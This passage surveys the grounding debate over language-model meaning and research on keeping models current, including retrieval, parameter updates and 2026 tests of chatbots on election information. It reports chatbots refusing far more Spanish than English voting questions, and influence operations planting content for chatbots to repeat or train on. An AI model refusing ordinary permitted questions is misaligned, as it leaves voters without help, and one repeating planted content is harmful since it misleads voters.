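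*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes Mandelkern and Linzen's use of this theory. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, one of the theory's founders, a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for whatever other people use it for. A language model may lack this intention, which Luke has. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection and replied that the intention could be very slight, like that of a small child who uses names correctly but couldn't explain what a name is. They leave open whether models have even this much.

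Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They point out that "grounding" can mean connecting a word to the world, to sensory impressions, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding or to a store of facts. They argue that only the connection to the world can give a model's words meaning of their own. They therefore don't think the colour and space experiments settle the matter. Some mapping between two structures is too easy to find, so a match doesn't establish that one is about the other.

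They don't think that adding perception would settle it either. A model that learned to predict complete recordings of everything millions of people had ever seen, heard and done would have rich links between words and sensations. But like a text-only model, it would be learning from records of other people's contact with the world. They think a model needs a causal connection to things, which can run through the people who wrote about them, and a training history that makes representing the world accurately part of its function.

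They argue that human feedback can supply this history. When people rank a model's answers partly by truthfulness, a false answer counts as a failure even if it is likely text. Interaction, which Lazaridou wanted for other reasons, then has the role that Bisk and colleagues gave largely to perception. A sceptic could reply that raters reward what they believe, so this training ties the model to their opinions at least as much as to the facts.

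Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Bender and Koller ask what a model can learn, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words refer to things, even if the model has learned nothing about how they do so. Both could be right, in which case a model's words would refer to Peano although the model had no grasp of how. This wouldn't make the model reliable, since Luke's word also refers to Peano and he is still wrong about who proved the theorem.

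## Keeping models current and factual

Lazaridou's fourth premise, that a model fixed at one date becomes outdated, is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers can train a model on text up to a certain date, then measure its temporal generalization, or how well it handles text written later.

The usual measure is perplexity. For a test text of *N* words, it is:

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁))

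The expression inside the outer brackets is the text-prediction formula given earlier, averaged over the words. A model that gave every word in the text a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing each time among 20 equally likely words.

### How a model goes stale

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiments behind Lazaridou's talk on static models. The researchers trained pairs of models, each with 287 million parameters, on equal amounts of text. The stale model's text stopped in September 2017, while the fresh model's text ran through 2018 and 2019. They then tested both models on predicting the same unseen articles from those two years.

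| Test text | Fresh model's perplexity | Stale model's perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, a public news collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| A larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap widened as the test articles got further from 2017. The percentages aren't a fair comparison between kinds of text, though, because the share of the fresh model's training documents that came from the test years was about 35% in the larger news collection and 6% in WMT.

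A 6% increase is minor on an average word. The fresh model typically gave the actual next word a probability of about 4.7%, and the stale one about 4.5%. Common nouns, the most frequent kind of word, contributed most to the overall decline, but predictions of names and numbers worsened fastest. Predictions also worsened faster for text about politics and sport than for text about lifestyle. The researchers picked out 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the poison used in a 2018 attack on a former Russian spy. The stale model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its overall figure.

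A model trained on older text with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than the smaller models, predicted text better overall but deteriorated at much the same rate. By the end of 2019, a smaller model trained on more recent text predicted better than it did. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about scale. Still, making a model larger probably doesn't keep it current, since a model of any size can't learn from its training text the name of a minister who takes office after that text ends.

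Lazaridou and colleagues accept that none of this is surprising, but they complain, as in the talk, that researchers rarely tested for it. For example, several of the tasks used to evaluate GPT-3 dated from 2014 to 2017, which overlapped with the period of its training data, so its training text may already have contained some of the answers.

### Updating the parameters

Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the team tried a less demanding method called dynamic evaluation. As new articles arrive in date order, the program makes small changes to the model's parameters that would have made each article easier to predict. On WMT news, this cut perplexity on the new words from 110 to 66. Overall perplexity fell only from 22.45 to 22.17 because the new words made up, by a rough calculation, less than 1% of the test text. Adjusting 198,000 of the parameters worked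 about as well as adjusting all of them.

The updates slowed the decline but did not stop it, and they made the model much worse at predicting older text. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because the same parameters store old and new knowledge, and training on new articles does not reward the model for keeping the old knowledge.

Another experiment in the paper seems to weaken the case for updating parameters. The team gave two models 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009 and supplied the article with each question. One model's training text ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009. Both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a correct one (1 is a perfect match). The extra year of training made no difference when the models had the article. But when the team asked models who held various government offices in 2019, without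 supplying an article, accuracy fell as the training data got older.

The new words showed a similar pattern. The first time one appeared in an article, the stale model's perplexity on it was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still within the text the model could use, and over 2,700 if it wasn't. A model can copy a word it has never learned if the word appears in that text. The reading test covers only a one-year gap and answers that could be copied from the article, but it suggests that giving a stale model the right document may help more than updating its parameters.

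### Looking things up

In *StreamingQA* (2022), Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, with Lazaridou as last author, compared the two remedies directly. They collected about 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020 and wrote or generated about 36,000 test questions, each with a date in 2020 when someone might have asked it. In their question-answering system, a retriever picked passages from an index of articles and a language model wrote the answer.

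Adding the 2020 articles to the index produced most of the improvement on recent questions, even when the language model's own knowledge stopped in 2019. Updating the language model as well improved results further. The two remedies helped with different questions. A model learns a lot about a president from thousands of articles, but having so many makes it hard for a retriever to find the passage that answers a question. With an obscure footballer, the model has learned little, but the retriever has few passages to search through. Models answering from memory scored 10 points higher on questions with the most common names than on those with the rarest, while the retriever's top result was right 5 points less often.

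Developers call the practice of tying answers to retrieved documents grounding in sources, which is a separate matter from connecting words to perception. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, extended it from a fixed archive to the web. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and did not train it any further. Their system works in three steps:

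1. Search. Send the question to Google Search word for word, collect the text of the top 20 pages, cut it into six-sentence paragraphs and keep the 50 that best match the question's wording.
2. Prompt. Show the model 15 worked examples, each consisting of evidence, a question and an answer. Then add one of the retrieved paragraphs and the new question, and sample four answers. Doing this for every paragraph gives 200 candidates.
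3. Rerank. Score each candidate using probabilities from language models, and return the best one.

The simplest score is the probability of the answer given the question and the paragraph. The best-performing score combined this with others, including the probability of the *question* given the answer and the paragraph. That probability is low when an answer comes from the paragraph but doesn't fit the question. The 2020 caption reranker used a similar idea, though here the language models needed no reward training.

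The researchers tested the system on simple factual questions (Natural Questions), questions that require linking two facts (HotpotQA), claims to check (FEVER) and yes-or-no puzzles, such as whether a sloth could watch a whole television episode underwater (StrategyQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | From memory | Search, simple score | Search, combined score | Correct passage supplied |
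|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

A 7-billion-parameter model with search beat Gopher without search on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Search can supply missing facts but not the ability to reason with them, so it did little for small models on the two reasoning tests, where they scored close to chance without it.

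On questions about events after 2020, beyond Gopher's training data, search raised accuracy from 15.8% to 22.4%. This result is the most relevant to premise 4 but also the least secure, since there were only 80 such questions and the gain was about five more correct answers. Accuracy also stayed below the 28.1% the same system scored on the full set of questions. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that what the model had memorised conflicted with what it retrieved.

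### Parameters, documents and experience

Methods for updating parameters have since improved. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on web pages from 114 months between May 2013 and July 2024, in date order. As in the earlier work, a model trained only on each month's new pages forgot much of the old material. The main remedy was replay, mixing old pages in with the new. In one version, half of each month's training text is new and the rest is drawn evenly from all earlier months.

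Replay, combined with a schedule that makes the updates gradually smaller, nearly matched the perplexity of models retrained from scratch every two years while using 2.6 times less computation. The best mixture of old and new data depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a stable programming library, but could hurt with PyTorch, a library that changes so quickly that old pages describe how it used to work.

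So the cost of updating is less of an obstacle than it looked in 2021, at least for small models judged mainly on text prediction. Lookup still has practical advantages for individual facts. A developer can add a document in minutes and delete it if it is wrong, and users can check the source. Training is better suited to knowledge spread over many documents, such as how a programming library works or what a new word means. The results from *StreamingQA* favour using both.

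Neither remedy ensures that a system learns from its own work. An agent that handles a company's database for months should get better at it, and the lessons it needs aren't in any news article. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on this kind of continual learning, measuring improvement separately from the models' existing abilities. The benchmark covers six fields, ranging from software engineering to forecasting epidemics (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, 2026). The agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems built to manage memory did worse than simply leaving earlier material in the model's input.

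*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on a sequence of levels in realistic office collaboration and likewise identified continual learning as a key challenge for current agents. On this point, Lazaridou's call for models that keep adapting has not yet been met. The test also connects premise 4 with her interest in interaction, since an agent's experience comes from what it tries and how other people respond.

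### Where retrieved evidence fails

A model can answer wrongly even when the search finds the answer. For Natural Questions, the 50 retrieved paragraphs contained the answer 85% of the time, but the system answered correctly only 38.4% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct passage, accuracy was still only 61.7%. Part of the shortfall came from marking that required an exact match, but much of it evidently arose after the search. Under the simple score, considering more paragraphs eventually made the answers worse. Lazaridou and colleagues suspected that the model gave high probabilities to wrong answers because they appeared in the retrieved text.

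Retrieval can still produce outdated answers if the index contains old pages. Suppose an election office's page from 2024 gives that year's registration deadline, and a chatbot cites it in answer to a question about 2026. A user who checks the page will find the deadline there and may become more confident in a wrong answer. In *StreamingQA*, when the retriever had no dates to use, the median gap in time between the articles it found for recent questions and the right ones was 1,101 days. Adding dates to the questions and articles cut that gap to 41 days.

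Bad sources are another problem. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses to its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the fair comparison is with existing search tools, which were never neutral or wholly reliable either.

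Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made a similar point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot, but that chatbots were becoming more accurate. Ideally, he added, election tools would draw on a curated, verified database rather than the open web.

### Chatbots on voting rules

Voting rules are a hard test of whether a system is current. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that the rules differ between US states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A model's training data may therefore contain many correct statements of a rule that doesn't apply to the person asking.

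Shortly before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), published the main results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. The whole project collected 151,872 answers with about 1.57 million citations, roughly ten per answer, so a lack of links was not the main problem.

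Results varied widely by product. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For 32% of voting questions in Spanish, the systems refused, returned an error or gave no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong deadline, but it leaves the voter without help.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison had found similar answers on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions, and Meta said it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over a decade.

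Other replies concerned a separate NPR experiment and did not explain the wrong deadlines. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, and four produced lists after first declining. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts, that such requests made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a September sample, and that it had since updated Claude's default instructions.

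The 13.9% figure supports the practical side of premise 4, though it combines outdated answers with other mistakes. It doesn't show how many errors came from the model's memory, an old web page or a misreading of a current one. It also can't be combined with earlier tests to show a trend. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers contained a factual error, but that study used different questions and a different standard. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude in the October test suggests that current systems can do much better than the worst of them.

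### Whose text updates the model

Keeping a model current also affects its values. *Mind the Gap* gives the example of the Black Lives Matter movement, which gained wide public support in 2020. A model trained before then could miss the change in how people discuss the movement and go on producing outdated, biased language. The paper also warns that new text may add prejudices or strengthen existing ones. It did not measure either effect. Low perplexity on recent text wouldn't show that a model had become less biased, since the model can also get better at predicting prejudiced text.

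Some people write new text to influence the models. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR found that political campaigns and influence operations were producing content for chatbots to repeat. The chatbots also generally shifted to less trustworthy sources when asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate. A developer can trace and block a planted page that a system retrieves, but the page's influence is much harder to find and remove once the model has been trained on it.

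For the same reason, a safety test of a continually updated model is valid only for a limited time. A developer who changes the parameters every month releases a slightly different model each time, so good results from January may not hold in June. Keeping the parameters fixed and relying on search avoids some of this problem, but the model's answers still depend on a web that changes daily.
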